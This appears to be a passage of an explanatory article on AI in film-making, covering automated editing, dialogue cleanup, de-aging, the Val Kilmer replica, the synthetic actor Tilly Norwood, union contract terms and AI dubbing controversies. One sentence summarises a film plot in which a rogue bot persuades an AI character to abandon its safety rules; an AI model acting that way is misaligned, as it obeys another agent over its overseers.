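Transcription is the easiest of these tasks to hand over, because anyone can check the text against the recording. Editors can then search the text instead of doing a lot of winding back and forth. This helps most on documentaries, where an editor may have hundreds of hours of interviews and no script. In the hearse scene, a text search would find every version of "Did that help?" but none of the moments when Nell silently eats her sandwich. To find those, an editor needs labels for the pictures. InterPositive's patented system could also help here, by letting an editor search for a slow movement towards the gate.

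A program can then assemble a first cut by following the script. When Nell asks "Did that help?", the line is much funnier over Ruth's muddy face, but a program would typically show Nell because she is speaking. It could learn to show the listener more often, but the right choice depends on what the audience already knows and what the editor wants them to notice.

An editor with six takes for each of a scene's ten shots can combine them in about 60 million ways, even before changing the order or moving a cut. Software can make thousands of these versions, but someone has to judge which are good. The editor might hold Ruth's stare for eight more frames, a third of a second, or put Nell's voice from the second take over the picture from the fifth. Weeks later, the director may cut the whole scene because the film already has a slow opening.

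A rough automatic cut may still save an assistant editor a day, or help an editor see quickly that a scene lacks a close-up. But an editor who starts from the program's selection may never watch the takes it left out, and one of those could contain the best performance.

The evidence that AI edits Hollywood films is so far much weaker than the evidence that it repairs their footage. A large share of Netflix's AI work was in post-production, but the examples it gave were all visual effects, so that share is little evidence that AI was used for editing.

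### Cleaning up the sound

Sound editors can use AI to separate an actor's voice from noise such as a rain machine, much as effects artists separate an actor from a green screen. The software first charts how much energy the recording has at each pitch from moment to moment. A model estimates how much of each small patch of the chart is speech, turns down the rest, and converts the result back into sound. Developers can train the model on clean speech mixed with noise, because they can compare its output with the original speech.

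Rain is hard to remove because its hiss covers the same high pitches as consonants such as "s" and "t". If the software removes too much sound, Nell seems to be speaking under water, so the sound editor adjusts the strength for each line. The editor often adds back some gentler rain so that her voice doesn't seem to come from a different place.

For the 2021 documentary series *The Beatles: Get Back*, Peter Jackson's team used machine learning to separate voices and instruments recorded together on one track. Фильм Про lists removing the roar of a wind machine from dialogue among the routine jobs that AI now does. The cleaned dialogue is still the actor's own recording, unlike a cloned voice. On an ordinary film, the main benefit is that fewer actors have to re-record their lines months later, when it is hard to match the original performance.

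Editors also use temporary music, usually borrowed from existing soundtracks, because a scene is hard to judge in silence. A music model can instead make a piece of exactly the right length and change it when the scene gets shorter. A poor tune does little damage if a composer later replaces it, but a director who hears it for three months may get attached to it and ask the composer for something almost the same. Generated concept art raised a similar problem for designers.

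### Drudgery and learning the craft

People who favour these tools often say that they only take away drudgery. Cherbetji (2026) argues in *Why AI orchestration is vital for VFX studios using open-source models* that automating repetitive tasks frees artists for more sophisticated creative work. He works for Foundry, which makes the compositing program Nuke, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. Jon Peddie Research reports that Affleck told colleagues he wants to remove the "logistical, difficult, technical stuff" so that they can concentrate on performance, and that he expects more human work as a result. The A.V. Club objected that a trained employee might be happy to do the same work for "money and benefits".

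Another objection to automating this work, which would apply even if nobody lost a job, is that junior staff learn the craft by doing the dull parts. An artist who has traced a few thousand frames knows how cloth lags behind a moving arm and how a blurred edge should look. She needs to know this to spot a bad matte, whether a person or a model made it.

For rotoscoping, this argument supports some manual practice but is weak support for years of it. Artists probably learn much more in each of their first few weeks of tracing than in their fiftieth. Effects companies also send a lot of rotoscoping to outside firms, whose artists may never meet the compositor who uses their mattes, so the work doesn't always lead to a better job. If a senior artist has time to explain a model's mistakes, correcting them could be better training than tracing by hand, because the mistakes are mostly in hair and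 blur.

The claim that AI takes over drudgery is weaker in editing, because logging footage is also how an assistant gets to know it. An assistant who has watched all 18 minutes of the hearse scene might remember the take in which Nell forgot her line, took another bite of the sandwich and was funnier than in any other take. The transcript of that take would show only that a line is missing. A company that automates logging should still pay its assistants to watch the footage.

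## De-aging, digital replicas and synthetic actors

Film-makers use AI for small changes to performances, such as extending an actor's blank look by half a second, and for three much bigger ones that people often confuse. De-aging makes a living actor look younger. A digital replica can put an absent or dead performer into scenes they never played. A synthetic actor is an invented character not based on any single real person.

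| | De-aging | Replica of an absent or dead performer | Synthetic actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose face appears | The actor's own, at an earlier age | The performer's | Nobody's in particular |
| Who gives the performance | The actor, on set | A stand-in, or the film-makers and their software | Usually the film-makers and their software |
| Who can refuse | The actor | The performer or, after death, usually the estate | Nobody, unless the face is recognisably a real performer's |
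| Example | Tom Hanks in *Here* | Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave* | Tilly Norwood in *Misaligned* |

Arguments about de-aging, digital replicas and synthetic actors often don't carry over from one to another. Tom Hanks agreed to be de-aged in *Here* and gave the performance himself on set, which settles most of the ethical questions about the film. Nobody can consent on behalf of Tilly Norwood, a synthetic actor, so the dispute about synthetic actors is mainly about jobs and whose work was used to train the models.

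### Making a face younger

Suppose the funeral-home comedy has a flashback to the sisters' first funeral, 35 years ago, and the actor who plays Ruth is now 60. Companies use different methods to make an actor look younger, but a common one works as follows.

The effects team collects a few thousand pictures of the actor's face from films she made at about 25, and a similar number from recent footage. Software crops the faces and lines them up, and artists discard the blurred ones. The old pictures need variety, because if she mostly made romantic comedies in her twenties, the model will have few examples of how she looked when she cried.

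The team then trains a model with two kinds of component. An encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into a picture. A 512-by-512-pixel picture of a face contains 786,432 colour values, while the list might have about a thousand numbers, too few to store every detail. The list therefore mostly records what varies between pictures, such as the angle of the head, the shape of the mouth and the light.

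The model has one encoder for both ages but a separate decoder for each. One decoder learns to rebuild the face at 60 and the other learns to rebuild it at 25. Because they share an encoder, the same numbers tend to mean the same expression at both ages. For each frame of the flashback, the software calculates

younger face = *D*₂₅(*E*(face at 60)),

where *E* is the encoder and *D*₂₅ is the decoder for age 25. If Ruth raises an eyebrow at 60, the result should be her 25-year-old face with the same eyebrow raised. The method needs no matching pairs of pictures, which is lucky because the actor never gave the same performance at both ages.

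A compositor fits the new face into the footage with a matte and matches its colour and grain. Artists then repair the hairline, the neck and any frames in which a hand crosses the face. They also have to compare the result with the original take, because the model may weaken an expression that was rare in the old pictures it was trained on. For example, if a character is trying not to laugh at a funeral, the model could remove the twitch at the corner of her mouth that makes the scene funny.

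Before these models, an effects company could smooth wrinkles and lift the jaw in every frame, which works best for taking off a few years. For a bigger change, artists built a younger head in 3D, with its own skin, eyes and hair, and made it follow the actor's recorded movements. They could turn and light this head however they liked, but they had to create every detail, and slightly wrong eyes or skin were enough to make it look dead. A trained model takes those details from real pictures, which saves a lot of labour but gives artists less exact control.

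### *Here* and *Happy Gilmore 2*

Robert Zemeckis's *Here* (2024) used a tool from the effects company Metaphysic to show Tom Hanks's character from high school to old age. According to The Hollywood Reporter's *For Hollywood, AI Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), the set had two monitors for every de-aged shot, one showing what the camera recorded and the other showing Hanks at the character's age in real time. After a take, he would run back to look and then change how he moved, for example by walking with more spring or getting up more stiffly from a couch.

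Hanks needed the second monitor because de-aging a face does not change the rest of the body. In *The Irishman* (2019), Robert De Niro, then in his seventies, plays a hit man over several decades. In one scene his character beats up a grocer, and many viewers noticed that he kicked like an old man despite his much younger face. A production can instead film a younger double and add the star's face, but the walk and gestures are then the double's. A monitor lets the star correct the performance during filming, as far as his body allows.

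*Here* cost $45m. The Hollywood Reporter guessed that the effects alone on *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008) cost about twice that. The comparison is loose, because for long stretches of *Benjamin Button* the artists put a computer-made head of an elderly Brad Pitt on other actors' bodies, which is harder than making Hanks younger. Jim Geduldick, who supervised virtual production on *Here*, said it would have been too expensive to make with the older methods. He had reason to praise the film's technology, but his claim is plausible for a drama that alters its leads' faces in so many scenes.

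The main disclosed example since then is *Happy Gilmore 2*, a 2025 Netflix comedy with Adam Sandler. In its shareholder letter that October, Netflix reported that the film-makers had used generative AI to make characters younger in the opening scene. Netflix didn't give the number of shots or the cost, so the letter is good evidence that a big streaming company now uses AI for de-aging, but not of how much money it saved. The scene was also a fairly easy test, because it is short and the 1996 original has plenty of images of the younger Sandler.

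### Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave*

Film-makers had used AI to recreate dead actors before Kilmer. *Furiosa* and *Alien: Romulus*, both from 2024, used Metaphysic's tools to bring back characters from earlier films, and both productions paid the estates and obtained their consent, according to The Hollywood Reporter. *As Deep as the Grave* uses a replica of Kilmer for far longer, about an hour and 17 minutes according to its director, Coerte Voorhees. The film ran to more than three hours in August 2026 (Lang, 2026, *Val Kilmer resurrected by AI in new film*), so the replica was in up to 43% of it.

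The film is about Ann and Earl Morris, real archaeologists who worked in Arizona in the 1920s. Voorhees wrote the part of Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist, for Kilmer, who accepted it but became too ill to film. The production started shooting in New Mexico in the autumn of 2020 and left the character out instead of recasting him, AP reported from the CinemaCon trade show. The film-makers later decided the story needed the priest. By then they couldn't afford to film again, according to NBC News' *An AI-generated version of the late Val Kilmer is starring*. Kilmer died of pneumonia in April 2025, and the production company, First Line Films, announced the AI version in March 2026.

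The production used photographs of a younger Kilmer, supplied by his family, and footage from his last years to show the priest over several decades. Voorhees studied Kilmer's performances in *Heat*, *Tombstone* and *Batman Forever*. He used recordings of Kilmer's voice made after an operation on his windpipe had damaged it. Father Fintan has tuberculosis, so the damaged voice suits him. The Vladar Company's *As Deep As The Grave*, a co-producer's account, calls this overlap "a kind of a bridge" between actor and character.

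In the Vanity Fair interviews reprinted with Lang's article, the film-makers describe making new Kilmer scenes entirely with AI. In some of them the priest speaks 1920s Navajo, a language Kilmer didn't know. In *Here*, by contrast, the model changed Hanks's face but a filmed performance determined his expressions. The Kilmer replica was also hard to keep consistent. Until shortly before First Line released a seven-minute clip in August, he looked a little older in some shots than in others, and Voorhees had to correct those shots.

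It is hard to say who gave this performance. Coerte Voorhees told CinemaCon that "Val Kilmer influenced this performance", but did not call it Kilmer's own. His brother John, the producer, argues that AI makes it as true as possible to what Kilmer wanted, down to his grin and a mole on his jaw. But Kilmer never played a scene as Father Fintan, so the film-makers could copy only how he had looked and moved elsewhere. He might have done something new with the part. Coerte also told Vanity Fair that it is best to "let the AI do as much of it on its own as possible", which is hard to reconcile with his brother's claim.

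The brothers have been more careful about permission. Kilmer's estate approved the replica, supplied material for it and was paid, and his daughter Mercedes has publicly supported the film. This appears to satisfy the actors' union, whose guidance, quoted by AP (2026), requires consent from an authorised representative or the union if the performer didn't give it before death.

Kilmer's own consent is less clear. Outlaw (2026), in *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some*, reports that Kilmer approved the performance, and John Voorhees has also said that Kilmer consented to being an AI character. However, the brothers said at CinemaCon that Kilmer signed up to act in the film, and that they later raised the idea of a replica with his children. He may well have liked the idea, since he had used AI to recreate his lost voice, but agreeing to play a priest is not the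 same as agreeing to let somebody else generate the performance after his death.

John Voorhees put the cost of the technology in "the thousands". His brother Coerte, the director, spent most of the summer of 2026 on the Kilmer scenes, so that figure can't include the full value of his time. Even counting his time, the scenes probably cost much less than taking a cast and crew back to New Mexico would have.

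The trailer shown in April was badly received. In *Fury Erupts as Val Kilmer’s Estate Announces Starring Role in AI Film*, Tangermann (2026) noted that a deep hood conveniently kept Kilmer's face in shadow in one clip, and that other scenes looked over-sharpened. A critic at World of Reel found Kilmer's eyes empty and saw the same fault in *The Irishman*. That film relied mainly on older computer graphics, so the fault isn't unique to generative AI.

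A three-minute clip from December was a harder test because it showed Kilmer half-naked in full daylight, fighting and talking in close-up. Outlaw saw none of the usual faults, such as extra fingers. Some viewers online called the acting soulless, while others said they wouldn't have known it was AI. Both groups had been told what they were watching, and people who already had strong feelings about it were probably the most likely to comment. A better test would show the clip to people who had never heard of the film and ask them about the acting before mentioning AI.

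No paying audience has seen the film. In April the brothers hoped to release it in 2026, but ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) gives 2027. Coerte Voorhees is cutting it down from a reported four and a half hours, according to The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026). He has compared its likely effect to that of *Star Wars*. So far there is better evidence that a small company can make a convincing three minutes of Val Kilmer than that audiences will want to watch 77 minutes of him.

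### Tilly Norwood

Eline van der Velden introduced Tilly Norwood at the Zurich Film Festival in 2025 as an AI actress and the first creation of Xicoia, her new AI "talent studio". Van der Velden is a Dutch actor and comedian who studied physics and founded the production company Particle6 in 2016. Particle6 had worked on 2,000 versions of the character, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Van der Velden said talent agencies were in talks about Norwood and that she wanted the character to become "the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman". NL Times' *Dutch-made AI "actrice" causing unrest in global film industry* (2025) reports that the actors Emily Blunt and Natasha Lyonne were among those who raised concerns. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, condemned the project. Much of the alarm was about the agency talks, because agents try to get their clients parts that other actors want.

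Norwood's known work since then is modest. Xicoia released a music video in March 2026, and that summer van der Velden made the ten-second police clip for The Economist. In July, Particle6 announced that Norwood would star in a feature film, *Misaligned*. Van der Velden will direct it, according to Williams in *AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood to star in comedy feature film Misaligned*. Apart from the Economist clip, all of this work comes from van der Velden's own companies, so the film is weak evidence that other producers want to hire Norwood.

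*Misaligned* is a comedy-drama set in the "Tillyverse", a digital world in the cloud. Norwood plays an AI with no body, childhood or memories of its own. In ¡Hola!'s synopsis, a rogue bot from the dark web persuades the character to abandon its built-in safety rules. Directors, writers and editors will work on the film alongside AI specialists, and ThePrint describes it as a "hybrid production". Particle6 announced the film without a release date, and a spokesperson said distribution talks were at an early stage (*AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film*, Oman Observer).

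Casting Norwood as an AI is clever because if the face seems a little blank or the movements slightly off, viewers can attribute that to the character. For the same reason, the film will be a poor test of whether a synthetic actor can replace a human one. A better test would be a generated Ruth in the funeral-home comedy, because she has to convince viewers that she has known her sister for 60 years.

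### The actors' contract of 2026

SAG-AFTRA's summary of its 2023 contract lists informed consent and payment as requirements for creating and using digital replicas of members, living or dead. These apply whether the producer scans the performer on set or builds the replica from other material. A producer also needs consent to put a performer's name and features into a prompt if the resulting character has that person's recognisable eyes, ears, nose or mouth. This would cover a request for a detective with a named star's eyes, but it doesn't seem to cover a face that a model derives from thousands of people, none of them recognisable.

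Norwood made that gap much more noticeable, and the 2026 contract partly fills it. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, which draws on the union's 18-page summary, a synthetic performer is created completely by generative AI and doesn't replicate a specific person. The studios say they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the film. The union can negotiate over any planned use, and the contract provides for arbitration.

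When members ratified the contract, TheWrap reported that a producer must show that a synthetic performer would be worth significantly more to the production than both a union actor and a digital replica of one. For example, a studio that wants a generated character for a stunt too dangerous for anyone to perform can't justify it by the danger alone, because a replica of a consenting actor would be just as safe, and the actor would get paid. The contract therefore steers studios that want AI performances towards replicas.

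Neither side defined "significant additional value", which weakens the clause. A studio might argue that a lower cost is valuable in itself. The union could reply that the clause refers to value for the motion picture, and that lowering the cost doesn't make the film better. The union's reading seems more natural, but an arbitrator may have to decide. According to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, the union expects the wording and the arbitration provision to restrict AI performers to a few unusual cases.

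The contract also changes some of the rules on replicas. StreamingMeme (2026), a brief digest of the union's contract page, lists terms on biometric data and on replicas made without a scan. According to the digest, producers must also be able to give a business reason for scanning a performer. This requirement should discourage the routine scanning of background actors that the union feared in 2023, though a studio could probably find a reason for most films with crowds.

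Members approved the contract in June with 91.4% of the vote, but only 19.3% of those eligible took part, so about 18% of eligible members voted for it. The result is poor evidence of what most actors think about AI, because turnout was low and the vote also covered pay and a merger of pension plans. Welk notes in *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* that some actors wanted an outright ban. The terms run from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, which is a long time given how much the technology has changed since 2023.

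### Replica laws and the Oscars

The contract binds only companies that have signed it. Against anyone else, a performer can usually rely on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and image. The United States has traditionally left this right to the states, so its strength depends on where the performer lives or where the case is heard.

California restricts digital replicas more than most states do. Since January 2025 it has not enforced some contract terms that let a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. Another California law requires filmmakers to get consent from whoever holds a dead performer's rights before using a replica of that performer, with exceptions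 for uses such as satire. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects voices as well as faces.

The main federal proposal is the NO FAKES Act. The version reintroduced in Congress in April 2025 would give everyone a national right over realistic replicas of their voice and likeness, which their heirs could inherit. This would most help performers in states with weak laws. It would do little about Norwood, because a law against copying real people doesn't easily cover an invented character.

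In April 2025, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences stated in its rules for the 2026 Oscars that generative AI would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. It asked voters to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. This test is easy to apply to *Here*, where Hanks's acting determines what the younger face does, but much harder to apply to an acting award for Father Fintan, since the director made most of the human choices. With a release in 2027, *As Deep as the Grave* would fall under a later year's rules.

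### Consent, controls and compensation

Alexandra Shannon of Creative Artists Agency, which represents many of Hollywood's biggest stars, told The Economist that some of her clients were worried in 2023 about protecting their faces and voices from AI developers. Now, she said, they are excited by the opportunities, provided they come with "three Cs": consent, controls and compensation. She is in a good position to know what stars want, but agencies earn commission on their clients' pay, so hers could profit from licensing replicas.

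The makers of *As Deep as the Grave* have a very similar slogan, "consent, collaboration, and compensation", but replacing "control" with "collaboration" matters. A living star with controls could limit a replica to one film, or reject a shot in which it has the wrong expression. Kilmer's family could collaborate with the director, but Kilmer himself couldn't reject anything. Controls also depend on bargaining power, because a star can walk away from a film over the approval of shots, but an actor with two lines probably can't.

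Some performers object to replicas even when the family has agreed. Jackson Rathbone, an actor in the *Twilight* films, called the Kilmer trailer disgusting and demanded an explanation from SAG-AFTRA. He also asked whether Mercedes Kilmer was profiting from her father's death. There is no evidence that money was her motive, but he identified a weakness in the rules, because an estate can usually be paid only if it consents to a replica.

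Joy Press raised a broader objection in Vanity Fair, that dead stars could keep taking parts from new ones. Consent doesn't resolve this, since the living actor who loses the part has no say in the contract. The objection applies less clearly to the Kilmer film, because Voorhees had no budget to film again with anyone. It would be much stronger against a studio that could afford to film the scenes normally but chose a replica of a famous actor over an unknown one.

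The Voorhees brothers compare their film to an actor playing a historical figure, as Kilmer played the singer Jim Morrison in *The Doors* (1991). The comparison partly supports them, since film-makers often portray dead people whose wishes nobody knows. But *The Doors* employed a living actor, and viewers could see that they were watching his interpretation of Morrison. Viewers of a replica with Kilmer's own face can much more easily mistake the film-makers' choices for Kilmer's.

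A public registry may soon make it easier for performers to decide for themselves. RSL Media, a non-profit co-founded by Cate Blanchett, planned to open it in June 2026 so that people in creative work could grant or withhold permission for AI uses. If Kilmer had been able to register his wishes, nobody would need to infer them from his having once accepted the part.

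## Dubbing and recutting for other languages and screens

When a film is finished, its distributor has to make versions for people who speak other languages and, increasingly, for people who watch on phones. Software can already do every step of dubbing without a translator or voice actor. *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it transcribes a video, translates the transcript, synthesises the new speech and attaches it as an alternative soundtrack. Rijo puts the audience for AI dubbing at 6 million viewers a day. Many of them are probably watching YouTube videos in which one person talks to a camera. A film is much harder to dub, because several characters talk to one another and the audience has to believe them.

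### One line from English into German

In July 2026, clips from *Deadly Patient*, a little-known 2018 thriller, spread across German social media because the German dialogue was so bad. *KI-Einsatz im Streaming* (Leclere, 2026) reports that "I should have died there" had become "Ich sollte da gestorben haben". The line follows the English almost word for word and is ungrammatical, because *sterben* (to die) forms its perfect tense with "to be", not "to have". German also expresses this kind of "should have" differently, and a correct translation is "Ich hätte da sterben sollen".

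A dubbed line must be grammatical and also fit the time the original actor takes to say it. If an actor in close-up says a line in exactly one second, and the German actor speaks at five syllables a second, the German line needs five syllables to match.

| Version | Syllables | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "I should have died there" | 5 | 1.0 seconds |
| "Ich sollte da gestorben haben" (the line in the film) | 9 | 1.8 seconds |
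| "Ich hätte da sterben sollen" (correct) | 8 | 1.6 seconds |
| "Ich müsste tot sein" ("I ought to be dead") | 5 | 1.0 seconds |

With the correct translation, the voice would continue for about 14 frames after the on-screen actor closed his mouth. The German voice actor would have to speak 60% faster to finish in time. "Ich müsste tot sein" fits, but it leaves out the word "there".

The adapter, who fits the translation to the picture, also has to watch the actor's lips. Prime Video's dubbing guidelines, last updated in May 2026, single out sounds that are easy to see in close-up, such as m, b and p. *Müsste* starts with an m, which is made with closed lips, but the actor on screen has his lips open for "should" at that moment. *Sollte* would match his lips better, but "Ich sollte tot sein" can also mean that somebody wants him dead. The guidelines put meaning ahead of lip movements, so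 the adapter should probably choose *müsste*. If the character points at a wrecked car as he says "there", the adapter has to rewrite the German line to include a word that matches the gesture.

A language model can write 20 five-syllable versions in seconds for the adapter to choose from. It also needs context from the scene. For example, German has a formal and an informal word for "you", and a single line of English rarely shows which one the characters would use. In another exchange Leclere quotes from *Deadly Patient*, one character says "Love you" after a kiss, the other replies "I know", and the next line is "Geh weg" ("Go away"). If the English was a teasing "Get out of here", the translation made a joke sound like a quarrel.

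Transcription and mixing are easier to automate. The distributor usually has the script and a separate track of music and effects to put under the new voices. If an old film has only one combined soundtrack, a model can separate the speech from the rest. The mixer then adds echo to the new voices to match the original scene, because a line recorded in a padded booth sounds wrong in a scene set in a stairwell. Software can estimate that echo from the original dialogue, but someone still has to listen to the result.

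### Voice cloning and voice transfer

Voice cloning produces speech from text. A model trained on many speakers turns a recording of the target voice, sometimes less than a minute long, into a list of numbers that describes the voice's timbre. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two people speaking at the same pitch. A second model uses the list and the written line to generate a sound chart like the one in noise-removal software, and a third turns the chart into sound.

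The cloned voice can sound very like the actor's and still deliver a line badly. The text "Ich müsste tot sein" doesn't show whether the character is relieved, bitter or showing off, so a model tends to produce a neutral reading. Some systems also copy the rise and fall of the original speech. This works for the line from *Deadly Patient*, where the stress falls on the fourth syllable in both languages ("died" in English and *tot* in German). But German often puts an important verb at the end of the sentence, and intonation copied from English can then stress the wrong word.

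In voice transfer, an actor, say a German one, performs the line, and the software keeps her words, timing and emphasis but gives her another person's timbre. It resembles de-aging, which keeps an actor's expression and changes the face. Disney's sound unit was apparently recruiting for voice transfer, among other skills, in June 2026, according to Slashdot. People still do the acting, but a production may need fewer actors, since one person could play five minor parts in different voices.

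The best-known use of voice software in a recent drama was to correct actors' pronunciation. In Brady Corbet's *The Brutalist* (2024), Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones have some lines in Hungarian, which is very hard for English speakers to pronounce. In January 2025 the film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, a native Hungarian speaker, revealed that the production had used software from the company Respeecher to correct certain sounds, partly with recordings of his own voice. After this drew criticism, Corbet said that the performances were the actors' own and that nobody had altered the English dialogue. Brody won the Oscar for best actor that March. Correcting a few vowels seems closer to ordinary dialogue editing than to voice cloning, because Brody had already acted the lines, but using Jancsó's recordings does make the voice slightly less Brody's.

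Cloning a dead dubbing actor's voice caused a sharper dispute in France. Elmarhar (2026) recalls in *An Actor Died. Months Later... His Voice Came Back* that Alain Dorval voiced Sylvester Stallone in French for decades, including in the Rocky and Rambo films. After Dorval died in 2024, the voice company ElevenLabs recreated his voice for a new Stallone thriller, *Armor*. His daughter said the family had agreed only to a test. Distributors have an unusually strong reason to clone a voice like Dorval's, because French audiences know it as Stallone's voice.

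### Redrawing the mouth

Lip adjustment changes the picture to match the new sound. The software tracks the actor's face and masks the mouth and jaw in every frame. A model trained on footage of people talking then generates a new mouth to match the German recording, taking the actor's teeth, skin and lighting from other frames. The actor on screen now closes his lips at the m in *müsste*. A compositor then blends in the new mouth and repairs the difficult frames, as with de-aging.

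The adapter can then worry less about individual sounds, but length still matters. If the German line were "Ich hätte da sterben sollen", the software would have to keep the actor's mouth moving for another 0.6 seconds, when he might already be listening to a reply. Redrawing the mouth can also damage the acting. If an actor says "Fine" through tight lips to show that his character is not fine, opening his mouth properly for the German word removes that signal.

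*Watch the Skies*, a Swedish science-fiction film, was the method's first big test in cinemas. It opened in 110 AMC cinemas in the United States on 9 May 2025, according to What to Watch's *Could a Swedish sci-fi movie's AI technology change foreign language movies forever?* The AI company Flawless altered the actors' lips with software called TrueSync, which works entirely in post-production, so it needs no special equipment on set, according to New Atlas' *First "visually dubbed" feature film hits US theaters this May*.

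*Hollywood Discovers Saarbrücken-Based Research for the Film Industry*, an announcement from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, the German institute whose research inspired the software, calls this the first fully AI-dubbed film. That is misleading, because the original actors recorded their own English dialogue in a sound booth, according to Engadget's *AMC Theatres will screen a Swedish movie 'visually dubbed'*. Gizmodo points out that the human recording and the actors' consent kept the film within the American actors' union's rules. This is probably the least objectionable kind of AI dubbing, but it works only if the cast can act in the new language. A Swedish cast may manage English but is unlikely to manage Japanese, Turkish and Portuguese as well.

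Amazon solved that problem by hiring other actors. In September 2026 it released new English versions of the first two seasons of *Maxton Hall*, a German romance that Amazon calls its most-watched international original series. Voice actors recorded the English dialogue, and Amazon then used AI and conventional effects to change the lips on screen. The third season, due on 9 December, will have the same option. A reviewer at Stuff found the altered version "surprisingly accurate", with a caveat about attentive viewers. Amazon hasn't disclosed how much of the work is automatic (TechSpot, *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI*, 2026), so it is hard to judge how much labour the method saves. It may not save any, since Amazon still pays for the human dub and adds a stage of effects work.

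Viewers notice when actors' mouths look wrong. In November 2026, Rawden's *The Internet Can’t Stop Talking About People’s Mouths* (2026) described how odd it was to watch *The Christmas Switch*, a Swedish Netflix film (Nordic Widescreen, *‘The Christmas Switch’*, 2026). The complaints alone can't show whether AI was to blame, because an ordinary dub can look just as strange, especially to English-speaking viewers, who see far fewer dubbed films than Germans do.

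### Amazon's withdrawn dubs

Amazon has been the most visible big company to try AI voices on films and series, and has had repeated problems. In 2024, voice actors accused Prime Video of using AI to dub Korean dramas into Spanish. One of them, Joel Gómez Jiménez, complained of poor sound and warned about the effect on jobs, according to the OECD's *Amazon Prime Video Accused of AI-Generated Voice Dubbing* (2024).

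Amazon began an official trial of AI dubbing on 5 March 2025, TechRadar reported, with 12 licensed films and series in English and Latin American Spanish. Amazon promised to use AI only on titles that had no dub, and to have language professionals check the quality.

Late in 2025, viewers found soundtracks labelled "AI beta" on several Japanese animated titles streaming on Amazon. Hodgkins's *Amazon Streamed AI English Dubs on Banana Fish* lists English dubs of the series *Banana Fish* and *Pet* and the film *No Game, No Life Zero*. All three also had AI dubs in Latin American Spanish, as did the series *Vinland Saga*. The voices were flat even in the most dramatic scenes, according to Engadget's *Amazon halts AI anime dub 'beta' after widespread ridicule*. Within days, Amazon had removed all three English dubs and most of the Spanish ones.

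*No Game, No Life Zero* is the most awkward case for Amazon, because an English dub with human actors had existed since 2017. Prime Video's credits still listed those actors while subscribers heard the AI voices. Kadokawa, a Japanese company behind the film, said it hadn't approved an AI dub "in any form", and the American distributor, Sentai Filmworks, said it hadn't known in advance. Amazon may have missed the existing dub, since licensed titles don't always arrive with every soundtrack. But it had publicly promised not to use AI dubs for titles that already had a dub, and checking the credits would have prevented this one.

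An outside supplier uploaded *Deadly Patient* to Prime Video through Prime Video Direct, and Amazon said it hadn't made the German soundtrack, according to WinFuture's *Amazon Prime Video stoppt peinlich-lustige KI-Synchronisation* (2026). The dubbing actor Sven Plate was among those who drew attention to the soundtrack. Amazon took the film down on 6 July 2026 because the dub fell short of its quality standards, and Leclere reports that the company removed other films too.

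Nobody outside the supplier can be certain how the soundtrack was made. RTL's *„Ich sollte da gestorben haben“* (2026) reported only that viewers and professionals suspected AI. They were probably right, but good language models no longer make such basic mistakes in German, so the supplier may have used an old or very cheap tool. The film mainly shows that a soundtrack this poor can reach a big streaming service if nobody listens to it first.

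Online ridicule is also a crude way to compare AI with human actors, because people share the funniest few seconds and ignore the rest. A fairer test would play native speakers the same scenes in both versions, unlabelled and in random order, and ask what each character was feeling. Flat acting would lead to wrong or uncertain answers, even if every sentence was grammatical. The test should also include some bad human dubs. Prime Video's guidelines warn against human actors who perform everyday conversations as if they were tragedies, and a slightly flat AI voice might occasionally convey a character's feelings better than that kind of overacting.

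### Titles that would otherwise have no dub

The best argument for AI dubbing is that most films are never dubbed into most languages. In 2024 Xataka On attributed this to cost, since a company has to pay for translation, voices and checking even if few viewers want a dub in that language.

Suppose a human dub of a series into Slovak costs $60,000 and would attract viewers worth $20,000. No company will pay for it. If an AI dub costs $5,000, including two days of checking by a Slovak speaker, a company gains $15,000 and viewers get a version they can follow. Young children and blind people benefit most, because they can't use subtitles. No voice actor loses work, because no company would have paid for a human dub.

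The same arithmetic applies to languages in which human dubs are profitable. Suppose the German version also costs $60,000 but attracts viewers worth $100,000. The AI dub is still $55,000 cheaper, so a company that cares only about profit will switch unless the worse acting drives away more than half of those viewers. Amazon's promise to dub only what nobody else would dub therefore goes against its financial interest, and *No Game, No Life Zero* shows that the promise can fail.

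An AI dub could also make a later human dub less likely. *Banana Fish* came out in 2018 and still had English subtitles but no English dub when the AI version appeared, so it wasn't an obvious candidate for an expensive human dub. But series sometimes become popular years after release, and a distributor may be reluctant to pay actors if an English dub already exists. A company that wants to keep its promise could therefore withdraw the AI dub whenever someone offers to make a human one.

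Prime Video's own list of what to look for when casting a voice starts with performance ability, ahead of how well the voice suits the character. By that standard, the anime dubs failed. A bad dub may still be better than none for a cookery programme or a documentary, where viewers mostly want information. It is worth much less in a tragedy, where viewers who can read subtitles would do better to use them.

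### Netflix and the German voices

Germany dubs nearly all its foreign films and series, and the same actor often voices a star for decades. Netflix's new contract for these actors includes a clause allowing it to use recordings of their voices to train AI. Many of them have refused to work for Netflix over the clause since early January 2026, and some productions have stopped, according to Galaxus. Magdalena Montasser, the German voice of Jenna Ortega in *Wednesday*, withdrew and explained her reasons on TikTok. In the animated series *Stranger Things: Tales from '85*, Netflix replaced Peter Flechtner, who had been the German voice of the police chief, Hopper.

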